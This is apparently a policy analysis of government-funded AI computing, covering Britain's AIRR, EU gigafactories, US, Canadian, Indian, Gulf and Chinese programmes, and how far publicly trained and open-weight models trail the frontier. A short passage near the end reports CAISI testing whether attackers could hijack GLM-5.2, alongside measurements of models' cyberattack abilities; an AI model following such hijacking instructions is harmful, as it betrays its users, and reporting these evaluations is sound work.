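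Both universities built quickly. Bristol settled the design of Isambard-AI in early 2024 and had the whole machine running by mid-2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* reports that Cambridge then received £36 million to increase its capacity sixfold by spring 2026. Cambridge launched the new machine, Zenith, in June. Cambridge University Hospitals describes Zenith as a replacement for Dawn, which had supported more than 350 projects.

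AIRR gives its users free computing time but no money. It measures this time in GPU hours, each equal to one AI chip working for one hour. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, first-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. That is enough to run about five chips day and night. Small companies developing a product can get 20,000, according to the government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The largest grants are for science. ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes a 2026 call that offered up to 1.4 million GPU hours per project, enough to run 160 chips for a year. Many projects therefore share AIRR, and none uses the whole machine for months to train one large model.

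The government wants AIRR to be 20 times as large by 2030. If the starting point is Isambard-AI, that means about 109,000 H100-equivalents. The biggest purchase announced so far is a £750 million AI supercomputer due in 2030. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £400 million of this for chips. The department planned to spend £150 million in summer 2026 on new chips designed for inference, and the other £250 million later, as the most promising designs mature. It hopes that British start-ups will win some of these orders.

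Supporting new chip designers can conflict with giving scientists a reliable computer. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, opened 18 months late because its advanced hardware and new software needed far more testing than expected, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026). A machine that combines several kinds of unproven chip could be delayed for the same reason. The government could limit the risk by buying mostly established chips and keeping the new ones in a separate part of the machine.

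Edinburgh is also getting a £750 million supercomputer, separate from the AI machine, that will mainly run simulations for many branches of science. That budget covers construction, five years of operation and a reserve for unexpected costs. As of June 2026, the government had not invited bids.

The Edinburgh machine has a long history of delay. In 2023 an independent review recommended that the government immediately build an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second and would be about 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2. The government drew up a plan, then cancelled it in 2024 because it couldn't afford it in the short term. The machine now planned will reach exascale speed only in the best case. It should start up in December 2027, 13 months after ARCHER2 was due to close. The funding agency, UK Research and Innovation, hopes that a few smaller machines will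 limit the disruption.

Such delays waste much of a supercomputer's useful life, which is only about five years. ARCHER2 ranked 22nd in the world when it opened in 2021, and the National Audit Office calculates that it would have ranked 13th had it opened on time. By the time of the audit it had fallen to 88th.

The European Union shares the cost of its public supercomputers with member states through a joint body called EuroHPC. By July 2026 EuroHPC was supporting 19 "AI factories" and 13 smaller outposts, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). An AI factory is a supercomputing centre with staff who help researchers, start-ups and small companies use it. One AI factory runs on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, which opened in Germany in September 2025. The EU paid half of JUPITER's €500 million budget, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia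 paid the rest.

Switzerland bought its Alps supercomputer outside this system. Alps opened in Lugano in September 2024 with 10,752 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, and cost about 100 million Swiss francs. It serves researchers in many fields, and Swiss universities have used it to train an open language model. Alps has twice as many chips as Isambard-AI and apparently cost less than half as much, although the two budgets may not cover the same things. Bristol had to build a new site for Isambard-AI, while Alps went into an existing national computing centre.

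### Machines that governments share with firms

The US Department of Energy used to buy supercomputers outright, but in October 2025 it announced several that companies would help pay for. Its deal with the chipmaker AMD, worth about $1 billion in public and private money, covers two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Lux and Discovery. The laboratory expected Lux in 2026 and Discovery in 2028. The companies supply the capital and the machines, the laboratory hosts the machines, and both sides use the computing power.

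Argonne National Laboratory made a similar deal with Nvidia and Oracle for two machines. The smaller one, Equinox, was to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and open in 2026. The larger, Solstice, would have 100,000. Each Blackwell chip has a little more than twice the rated speed of an H100, so Solstice would have about 230,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as El Capitan and slightly more than Colossus had in March 2025. By sharing the cost, the laboratories can get a much larger machine than the government has bought by itself, but their scientists will have to share it with the companies.

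The machines belong to the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It aims to connect the national laboratories' computers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to speed up their work. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the programme depends on the department's existing budget and on what Congress adds. Critics say it draws money away from other science after a year of heavy cuts. They also complain that researchers had only six weeks to write their first proposals, that nobody peer-reviewed them, and that companies will be able to use some of the resulting data.

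The European Union is planning a larger project of up to seven "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 AI chips, at least three or four times as many as its biggest AI factories have. The European Commission estimates that each will cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). At Epoch AI's price of $44 billion per gigawatt, this would buy 105–130 megawatts per site, less than half of what Colossus drew in early 2025. All seven would cost about €30 billion ($35 billion), less than the $41 billion cost of Meta's planned data centres in Louisiana and Texas.

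Companies would provide two-thirds of the €30 billion. The EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion, mainly by promising to buy computing time for researchers, public bodies and businesses. A bank is more willing to lend to a data centre that has already sold part of its capacity.

Much of the public money is uncertain. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that in July 2026 only about €1 billion was committed, and that the chips would still be American. The EU's own contribution would eventually reach €5 billion, but the other €4 billion depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which member states are still negotiating.

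The public share may also be smaller than it looks. The Commission puts it at 34% of the cost, but the money pays only for AI chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays an investigation by the news outlet Reporter. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre. If the 34% applies to hardware alone, the public would pay for about 23% of each site and nothing towards staff or electricity.

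Bidders interviewed by Reporter were more worried about demand. Few European companies train their own models, so few want to rent the machines for training. The rules require each site to reserve half of its capacity for training, but the experts Reporter spoke to put training at about 30% of current demand. The Commission could relax this rule fairly easily, but it can't create customers.

The schedule has slipped too. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the plan in February 2025, but EuroHPC didn't open the bidding until 30 July 2026. The deadline was first set for 12 November, but TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* gives new deadlines of 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in the first half of 2027 and wants them to start operating within 18 months. Even on that schedule,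 nearly four years could pass between the announcement and the start of operations.

Some companies are still interested. The Spanish telephone company Telefónica is bidding with the Spanish government and the bank Santander. Telia and Nokia lead a group that would spread one gigafactory across Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but has doubts about the economics.

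Smaller partnerships have moved faster. Gefion, a Danish AI supercomputer, opened in October 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia H100s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, owns it with Denmark's state investment fund. Gefion received another 500 million kroner (€67 million) in November 2026, according to Euronews' *More computing power, more jobs?* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the cost of one gigafactory.

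### Paying for access to other people's machines

Subsidies reach users quickly, but governments can also stop them easily.

In the United States, a federal task force proposed in January 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource, but Congress did not provide the money. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, using existing budgets and company donations. The pilot is open to academic researchers and teachers, and by late 2025 it had supported about 600 projects. The foundation was then looking for an organisation to run a permanent version, and offered up to $35 million over five years. That would pay for staff and administration, but not for anything close to the computing power the task force proposed.

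Canada's AI Compute Access Fund pays part of the cloud bills of small and medium-sized companies. In November 2026, the government raised the fund from C$300 million to C$1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). The fund has awarded just over C$118 million to 89 companies, or about C$1.3 million each. Its first new call is for health and life sciences. It will now pay a larger share of the bill when a company uses computing that Canadians own and run. This should help Canadian cloud providers, but start-ups may get less computing for their money if those providers charge more than their American competitors.

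Canada has also promised its AI companies access to 500 megawatts of "sovereign" computing. It has about 300 megawatts of AI data centres, according to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). In the budget document quoted by BetaKit, the government promises only financial tools to attract private capital, although Stan describes the 500 megawatts as the government's own. The tools include offtake agreements, in which a customer commits to buying a data centre's output in advance, and backstops, in which the government covers the loss if the customer fails to pay.

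These tools address a difficulty for start-ups. Banks want a data centre's customers to have good credit, so builders prefer a large foreign customer to a young Canadian one. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, told BetaKit that start-ups face a "chicken-and-egg" problem. If the government guarantees the start-ups' orders, the builder can borrow against them.

A guarantee costs nothing at first but could become expensive. By Epoch AI's estimates, 500 megawatts of data centres would cost around $20 billion to build and more than $4 billion a year once the cost is spread over the life of the equipment. If Canada guaranteed all of it and start-ups used only half, the government could owe about $2 billion a year, nearly three times the whole Compute Access Fund. The government hasn't settled the terms and will probably guarantee less than this, but it is hard to tell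 from a promise measured in megawatts how much taxpayers might have to pay.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years. A little under half is for computing. By late 2025, private companies had made about 38,000 chips available to approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies, almost four times the original target of 10,000. The government pays up to 40% of the price, which brings the average cost to users below a dollar per chip-hour.

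Spending has been much slower. India budgeted ₹20 billion for the mission in 2025–26 and later cut this to ₹8 billion. The year before, it had cut the budget from ₹5.5 billion to ₹1.7 billion. The figure of 38,000 chips is therefore what companies have offered, and the public has paid for far less. This need not mean that the programme failed, because the government pays the subsidy only when people use the chips.

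### State capital in companies

The Gulf states have invested on a larger scale, mostly through companies that they or their rulers control. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, the venture OpenAI announced in January 2025 to build data centres in the United States. In Abu Dhabi, the local company G42 is developing a data-centre campus meant to reach five gigawatts. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first gigawatt, and the partners aimed to open 200 megawatts of it in 2026. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company in May 2025, Humain, whose first order was for 18,000 Nvidia chips.

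The whole Abu Dhabi campus would cost around $200 billion at Epoch AI's prices, but the partners have committed to only part of it. No elected legislature votes on most of this money, and the funds publish few details of what they have spent. Access is also commercial, so a university in Abu Dhabi doesn't automatically get any chips. OpenAI and other tenants decide what to run on the machines, subject to their contracts and American export rules.

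China supports computing in several ways, including through guidance funds, which combine government money with money from state banks and private investors to buy shares in companies the government wants to help. The third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), and an AI fund set up in 2025 has 60 billion yuan. Registered capital is what shareholders have promised to pay in over time, so neither figure measures spending.

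Since 2022 China has also been building a national computing network that connects users in the east to data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. By mid-2024 officials counted 43.5 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) of direct investment in its eight hubs, and more than 200 billion yuan including related projects. About 63% of the server racks were in use. In 2025 press reports described many newer AI data centres, often built by local governments and inexperienced companies, as mostly idle. Some had chips poorly suited to what customers wanted. The gigafactory bidders fear that data centres in Europe will also sit idle, and a government that measures success by the number of chips installed may not notice the unused capacity in time.

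Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of the machines, partly because states support private owners. According to Epoch AI, the category overlaps with sales to smaller cloud companies. A government loan or a promise to rent capacity could be enough to qualify a purchase. Governments therefore influence the destination of many more chips than they own, but the 15% figure doesn't show how much public money they spent or whether they could decide who uses the chips.

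### Evaluations of the British programme

In November 2026 the British government published an evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. The consultants called the speed of construction "remarkable" compared with other government projects. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 universities. Most users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said that AIRR had led to new products, services or other innovations.

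That is encouraging, but it comes from asking people who had received free computing time. To measure AIRR's effect, the consultants would need to compare its users with similar applicants who were turned away, some of whom may have rented chips elsewhere and produced the same results. The programme is well suited to this comparison because it already scores applications and rejects some.

Evidence conflicts on whether AIRR is large enough. London Economics found that its capacity met demand in the first phase. But the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more applications than it could accept, and that the machine had about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. Both findings can be true, because the London Economics evaluation covers an early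 period and people ask for more of something that is free. London Economics also saw signs that capacity was becoming tight as the government gave computing time to start-ups backed by its Sovereign AI venture fund.

The government also published an estimate that its investments in AI computing return £6 for every £1 of public spending. This figure deserves less weight than the user counts, because it covers all of the government's investments in AI computing, and Isambard-AI has been open for little more than a year. The National Audit Office found that officials choosing research facilities don't rely much on such ratios, because discoveries are so hard to value in advance.

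Salmon reports that another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that British users need 33–40 billion H100-hours a year now and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure looks far too high. Using 33 billion hours a year would take about 3.8 million H100s running without a break, almost a fifth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of demand. If that refers to hours, those facilities would need more than 500,000 H100s, about 100 times as many as Isambard-AI has. The survey behind the estimate overrepresented people who already use national facilities, which might explain part of the error. Britain probably does need much more computing, but these estimates are too unreliable to determine how much the government should buy.

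Evaluations also go out of date quickly. Isambard-AI ranked 11th among the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2025 and 15th a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The ranking is based on scientific calculation and leaves out many company machines, so Isambard-AI's true position among AI machines is lower.

### What £750 million will buy in 2030

Britain's planned AI supercomputer will cost £750 million, or about $1 billion. If the trends measured by Pilz and colleagues continue, the hardware of the world's leading machine in 2030 will cost $200 billion. Britain's budget is 0.5% of that:

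$1 billion ÷ $200 billion = 0.005

This slightly overstates Britain's position, because only £400 million of the budget is for chips. Colossus cost about $35,000 per H100-equivalent in early 2025, and a dollar buys about a third more performance each year. At that rate, the £150 million set aside for 2026 would buy about 8,000 H100-equivalents, and £250 million in 2030 would buy about 43,000, giving the machine roughly 50,000 in total. That is nine times as many as Isambard-AI has, about 3% of what OpenAI could use at the end of 2025, and 0.2% of the leading machine projected for 2030. The new chips might be much better or worse value than the trend implies, so the real number could easily be half or twice as large. Unless they are much cheaper, the government will also need other machines to reach its twentyfold target.

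A machine of this size could still do a lot. Belfield's figure for GPT-4 implies that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and developers usually achieve around 40% of that. If the 43,000 H100-equivalents bought in 2030 could all work on one training run, they would need:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (43,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.2 million seconds, or about two weeks

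Isambard-AI would need three and a half months for the same job. But even the new machine would need almost two years for a run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Britain could use the new machine to repeat the leading developer's work from 2023, but not to keep up with such companies in 2030.

Most researchers don't need to train a model that large. The same 43,000 H100-equivalents could support more than 250 projects at once, each with as much computing power as AIRR's largest science grants now provide. Isambard-AI's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, says in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* that researchers couldn't train a large language model from scratch on a public machine in Britain until it opened. Its users have since worked on AI safety, the early diagnosis of dementia from health service data, and cameras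 that detect illness in dairy cows. The new machine could also run open-weight models on confidential records that a hospital wouldn't want to send to a foreign company. The inference chips the government is buying first would suit that work well.

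## Limits other than money, and the cost of following the leaders

A government that has the money for a frontier machine still needs chips, electricity and people who know how to use them. Which of these is scarcest depends on the country. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014 and generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, but its output of AI chips in 2025 was probably only 1–4% of the American total (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). China has enough land and power for every chip it could plausibly make. In the United States and Europe, a lack of electricity more often holds projects up.

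### Chips and export rules

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But a government has to compete for those chips with hyperscalers that buy more every year, and suppliers have little reason to put an occasional customer ahead of them.

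Governments outside the United States also depend on American export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule capping exports of advanced chips to most countries, based partly on each country's security relationship with the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the rule a few months later. A public project that replaced its chips every few years would need several American administrations in a row to allow the exports.

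Smuggling is a poor substitute for buying chips legally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That is less than half the cost of Colossus's hardware.

### Electricity and the price of delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the costs, taxes and revenue of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries. In their model, the US site is worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one assumption at a time.

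| Change | Loss of value over the site's life |
|---|---|
| The site opens one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers pay 60% | $172 million |

Delay costs so much because a full data centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month. Electricity costs less than 5% of that revenue. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the construction cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour does little to reduce the total.

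The time from approval to the first running chips varies widely by country. A large project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The grid causes most of the delay. In 2023 a new American power source took an average of five years to connect to the grid, compared with less than two years in 2000–2007. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five.

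Many companies avoid the queue by burning gas on site, which can save a year or more. This is getting harder because GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, since companies keep much of the relevant data private. The results also depend on strong demand. A 5% rise in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%, which is more than the value lost to a one-year delay. If customers disappeared, opening early would be worth much less and electricity prices would matter more.

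The $550 million doesn't apply directly to a public research machine, which may have no paying customers. But a delay still reduces the machine's value, because its chips age before researchers can use them.

### A machine that arrives four years late

Suppose a government orders a machine equal to the best in the world, and it arrives four years later. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company machines improved 2.7 times a year. By the time the government's machine starts up, the leader would be ahead by a factor of:

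2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 53

A four-year delay is realistic, since the EU's gigafactories will take nearly that long if they keep to schedule. Companies also wait about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre to be built, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the leader improves about sevenfold in that time. They compensate by ordering a machine much bigger than today's best. A government with a four-year schedule could do the same, but it would have to order a machine 53 times as powerful as any in existence.

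The growth rate has held up so far. Colossus had 200,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, and by November 2026 the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had about 1.5 million. At that rate, about 3.3 times a year, the late machine would be almost 120 times behind. But the rate is based on only two machines, and growth may slow. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, growth since March 2025 will have averaged about 2.8 times a year, close to the original figure.

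The factor of 53 applies if the government chooses the chips when it places the order. If the government instead fixes only the budget in the contract and chooses the chips just before delivery, it benefits from four years of progress. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49% more AI computing power each year, a faster rise than in the older data. At that rate, the same budget would buy 4.9 times as much after four years, and the machine would be about 11 times behind. Britain plans to buy chips for its AI supercomputer in two batches, which captures some of this gain.

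### Staff and room for experiments

Lockwood thinks staff are the biggest obstacle to a public frontier project, and the pay gap is large. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, even for senior people. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pays junior researchers $100,000–200,000, so American salaries aren't essential for building a strong model. But DeepSeek recruits mostly in China, and a public project in California or London would have to compete directly with the American companies.

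The salaries would be a small expense. Paying 500 researchers a million dollars a year each would cost a government $500 million a year, a little over 1% of the yearly cost of the 2030 machine that Pilz and colleagues projected. Pay rules, and the anger of voters and other public employees at such salaries, are harder to overcome. The US national laboratories partly avoid the pay rules because contractors employ their staff.

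Those researchers would also use far more computing time for experiments and other research than for the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final training run used less, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

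Public supercomputers are badly organised for building frontier models, because each team shares the machine with many others and applies for time months in advance. A team building a frontier model needs to test an idea and, if it fails, try another the same week. A government that wanted such a model would have to reserve much of a machine for one team for years and turn other scientists away.

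### What governments can do that companies cannot

Governments can make land available, issue permits and plan the electricity grid. The Emirati government can tell its state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. Other governments have to do more, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper describes several methods. France has identified twelve sites with land permits already in place, and four other sites, beside power stations, that could be connected almost immediately. Britain hopes its AI Growth Zones will cut up to five years from the wait for a grid connection. Grid operators can also charge developers to stay in the queue, and people in the industry say that two-thirds of requests are withdrawn as a result.

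Power grids are built for the busiest hours of the year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could supply another 110 gigawatts of data centres if those centres reduced their demand 1% of the time.

A government can use all these powers to help private builders, as the Carnegie paper recommends. The paper argues that subsidising electricity for data centres would probably waste public money, because the industry is already profitable and mainly needs speed. A government could also offer a company faster permits in return for some of its computing capacity, and give that capacity to universities. If a 5% loss of revenue lowers a site's value by as much as a 5% gain raises it, the company could give up about 3% of its capacity to open a year earlier and be no worse off.

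If approval is faster, officials may miss environmental damage, and hurried grid connections can strain old equipment. Many Americans also oppose new data centres because they worry about electricity bills, pollution and jobs. A public project would probably face the same opposition.

The US government can also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put some customers' orders ahead of others'. This could help a public project get transformers, turbines or chips. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that such orders could easily misfire in a fast-moving industry, and it favors increasing supply over directing it. The law is also of limited use for chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and other governments have no comparable power over Nvidia.

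A government's more distinctive advantages are its classified data and security services. A company can't buy intelligence reports or weapons test results, or run a counter-espionage service. But a government can use its classified data without training its own model, by running a company's model on a classified network, as the Pentagon has done with Anthropic's.

### How far behind the followers are

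A government might be content to stay some distance behind the leaders. Open-weight models are the best guide to what that would mean, and Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones.

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a mix of public and unpublished tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Their estimates range from four to eight months.

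| Tester | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 8 months |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4–7 months |
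| Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro seemed only two months behind. It scored 97% on a set of hard school mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, on purpose or by accident.

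*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap if testers rent open models from companies that run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own servers.

The gap also changes with each release. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third on one widely used index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says Moonshot did this with far fewer resources. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The gap was still large in the most sensitive areas. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to CAISI. Anthropic's Mythos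 Preview had scored 57% on the same test.

These estimates mostly compare models that people outside the companies can use, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps its best model to itself for several months.

### The falling price of yesterday's frontier

Following the leaders gets cheaper because the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level and the task. A job that costs $1,000 today might cost about $110 in a year at the slow end and about $1 at the fast end. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.5. The rest comes from smaller models, better software and price competition.

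For many routine tasks, an older or smaller model is good enough. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that such models can cost up to 50 times less. Total bills may still rise, because people use more AI as it gets cheaper and better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply it.

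A government can follow the frontier several months behind by downloading open-weight models instead of training its own, paying only for the machines that run them. But companies may stop releasing their models. Meta argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Epoch AI thought Meta was retreating from them and saw signs that Alibaba was too. A government could keep using the last version it had downloaded, but that version would soon be out of date.

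### What DeepSeek showed about cheap training

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. Many people concluded that almost any government could now afford frontier AI.

R1 showed that a follower could save a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a very uncertain guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But the $5.6 million covered only the rental value of the chips for the final run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the price of DeepSeek's own cluster.

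Later models support the same distinction between a cheap run and a cheap company. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. On Epoch AI's index it scored 148, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. With its 5,448 chips working at 40% of their rated speed, Britain's Isambard-AI could repeat Kimi K2.5's final run in:

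5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (5,448 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.7 million seconds, or about a month

So at least one existing public machine is big enough for this kind of run. But final runs account for only about 10–23% of research compute at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied. If a British project split its compute between experiments and the final run in the same proportion, it would occupy all of Isambard-AI for four to ten months. The project would also need researchers as good as Moonshot's.

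Followers do better than would be expected from their compute alone. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year, so a developer that can afford only a tenth of the leaders' training compute should be about 17 months behind. The measured lag is four to eight months.

Epoch AI considers how followers could make up the difference. They could invent better methods, but the richer companies can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. They could also copy the leaders' methods, as a small academic team did when it came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months. But the leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their work.

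The third way is distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Epoch AI thinks this helps most and could reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Interconnects disagrees about its importance and thinks distillation from American models played at most a small part in Kimi K3.

A government would find distillation awkward. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and a public agency could hardly do this without Anthropic's permission. It could legally learn from open-weight models whose licences allow it, but those are already behind the leading models. Followers may also fall further behind if the leading companies use their best models to speed up their own research, even if the difference in compute stays the same.

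### Models that public money has paid for

Several governments have paid for models as well as machines. Their training compute is easy to estimate, because training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) the model learns from. The last column compares the results with Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

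| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% of GPT-4 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10% of GPT-5 |
| Olmo 3 32B (United States) | November 2025 | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2% of GPT-5 |

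Swiss public universities trained Apertus on the Alps supercomputer. At $2 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost roughly $9 million. On the general language tests its developers published, Apertus did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model Meta had released 14 months earlier that was itself behind the frontier. A few months later, Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with slightly less compute than Apertus, so a shortage of chips can't be the main reason for Apertus's weaker results. Apertus's developers had different aims, which included publishing the training data and methods as well as the weights, respecting website owners' opt-outs, and covering more than 1,000 languages.

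The project also had to run the model for the public, and it shared that work among several hosts. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the model runs on machines provided by Amazon in Switzerland and a commercial provider in Norway, as well as on public supercomputers in Switzerland and Australia, among others. This is a cheap way to offer a public model, but it depends on the hosts' continued generosity.

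Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that relied mainly on private donations before the National Science Foundation promised it $75 million in 2025. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Some of that reduction came from distillation. Olmo 3 is still a small model and is unlikely to match GPT-5. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute for its main training run would cost less than $2 million.

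The Emirati experience is less encouraging for a country that wants to keep up alone. A government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon. Depending on the test, the model performed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That was closer to the frontier than Apertus got two years later. But in September 2025, an Emirati university and the company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on an open-weight model from Alibaba.

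In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry picked five company-led teams to compete to build a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, and supported them with chips, data and staff. The first evaluation, in January 2026, eliminated two teams. One was led by the internet company Naver and had used a component from Alibaba's models, although the contest was meant to produce independent Korean technology.

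Whether a team reaches 95% depends heavily on the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 97% of GPT-5.5's score in school mathematics, but only 56% on CAISI's private programming test. A ministry that wants to know how far behind its teams are should use tests the developers have never seen.

### What a lagging model is good for

Even a two-year-old model can summarise documents, translate letters, answer routine questions about benefits and help programmers with ordinary work. Running it on public machines protects confidential records and reduces dependence on foreign suppliers.

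For most of these uses, a government could download a foreign model instead of training one. Security is one reason for caution. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports security weaknesses and censorship in earlier DeepSeek models. Newer models may be safer. CAISI tested whether attackers could make GLM-5.2 follow their instructions. The model resisted all the publicly known attacks CAISI tried, but it was easier to hijack than closed American models when CAISI's software searched for new attacks.

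Public training makes most sense where it provides something companies don't. Scientists who study how a model learned a fact or a prejudice need its training data, which is available for Apertus and Olmo but not for most commercial open-weight models. Speakers of small languages may also get a better model from a public project than from a company that sees no market in them. Neither purpose requires a model near the frontier.

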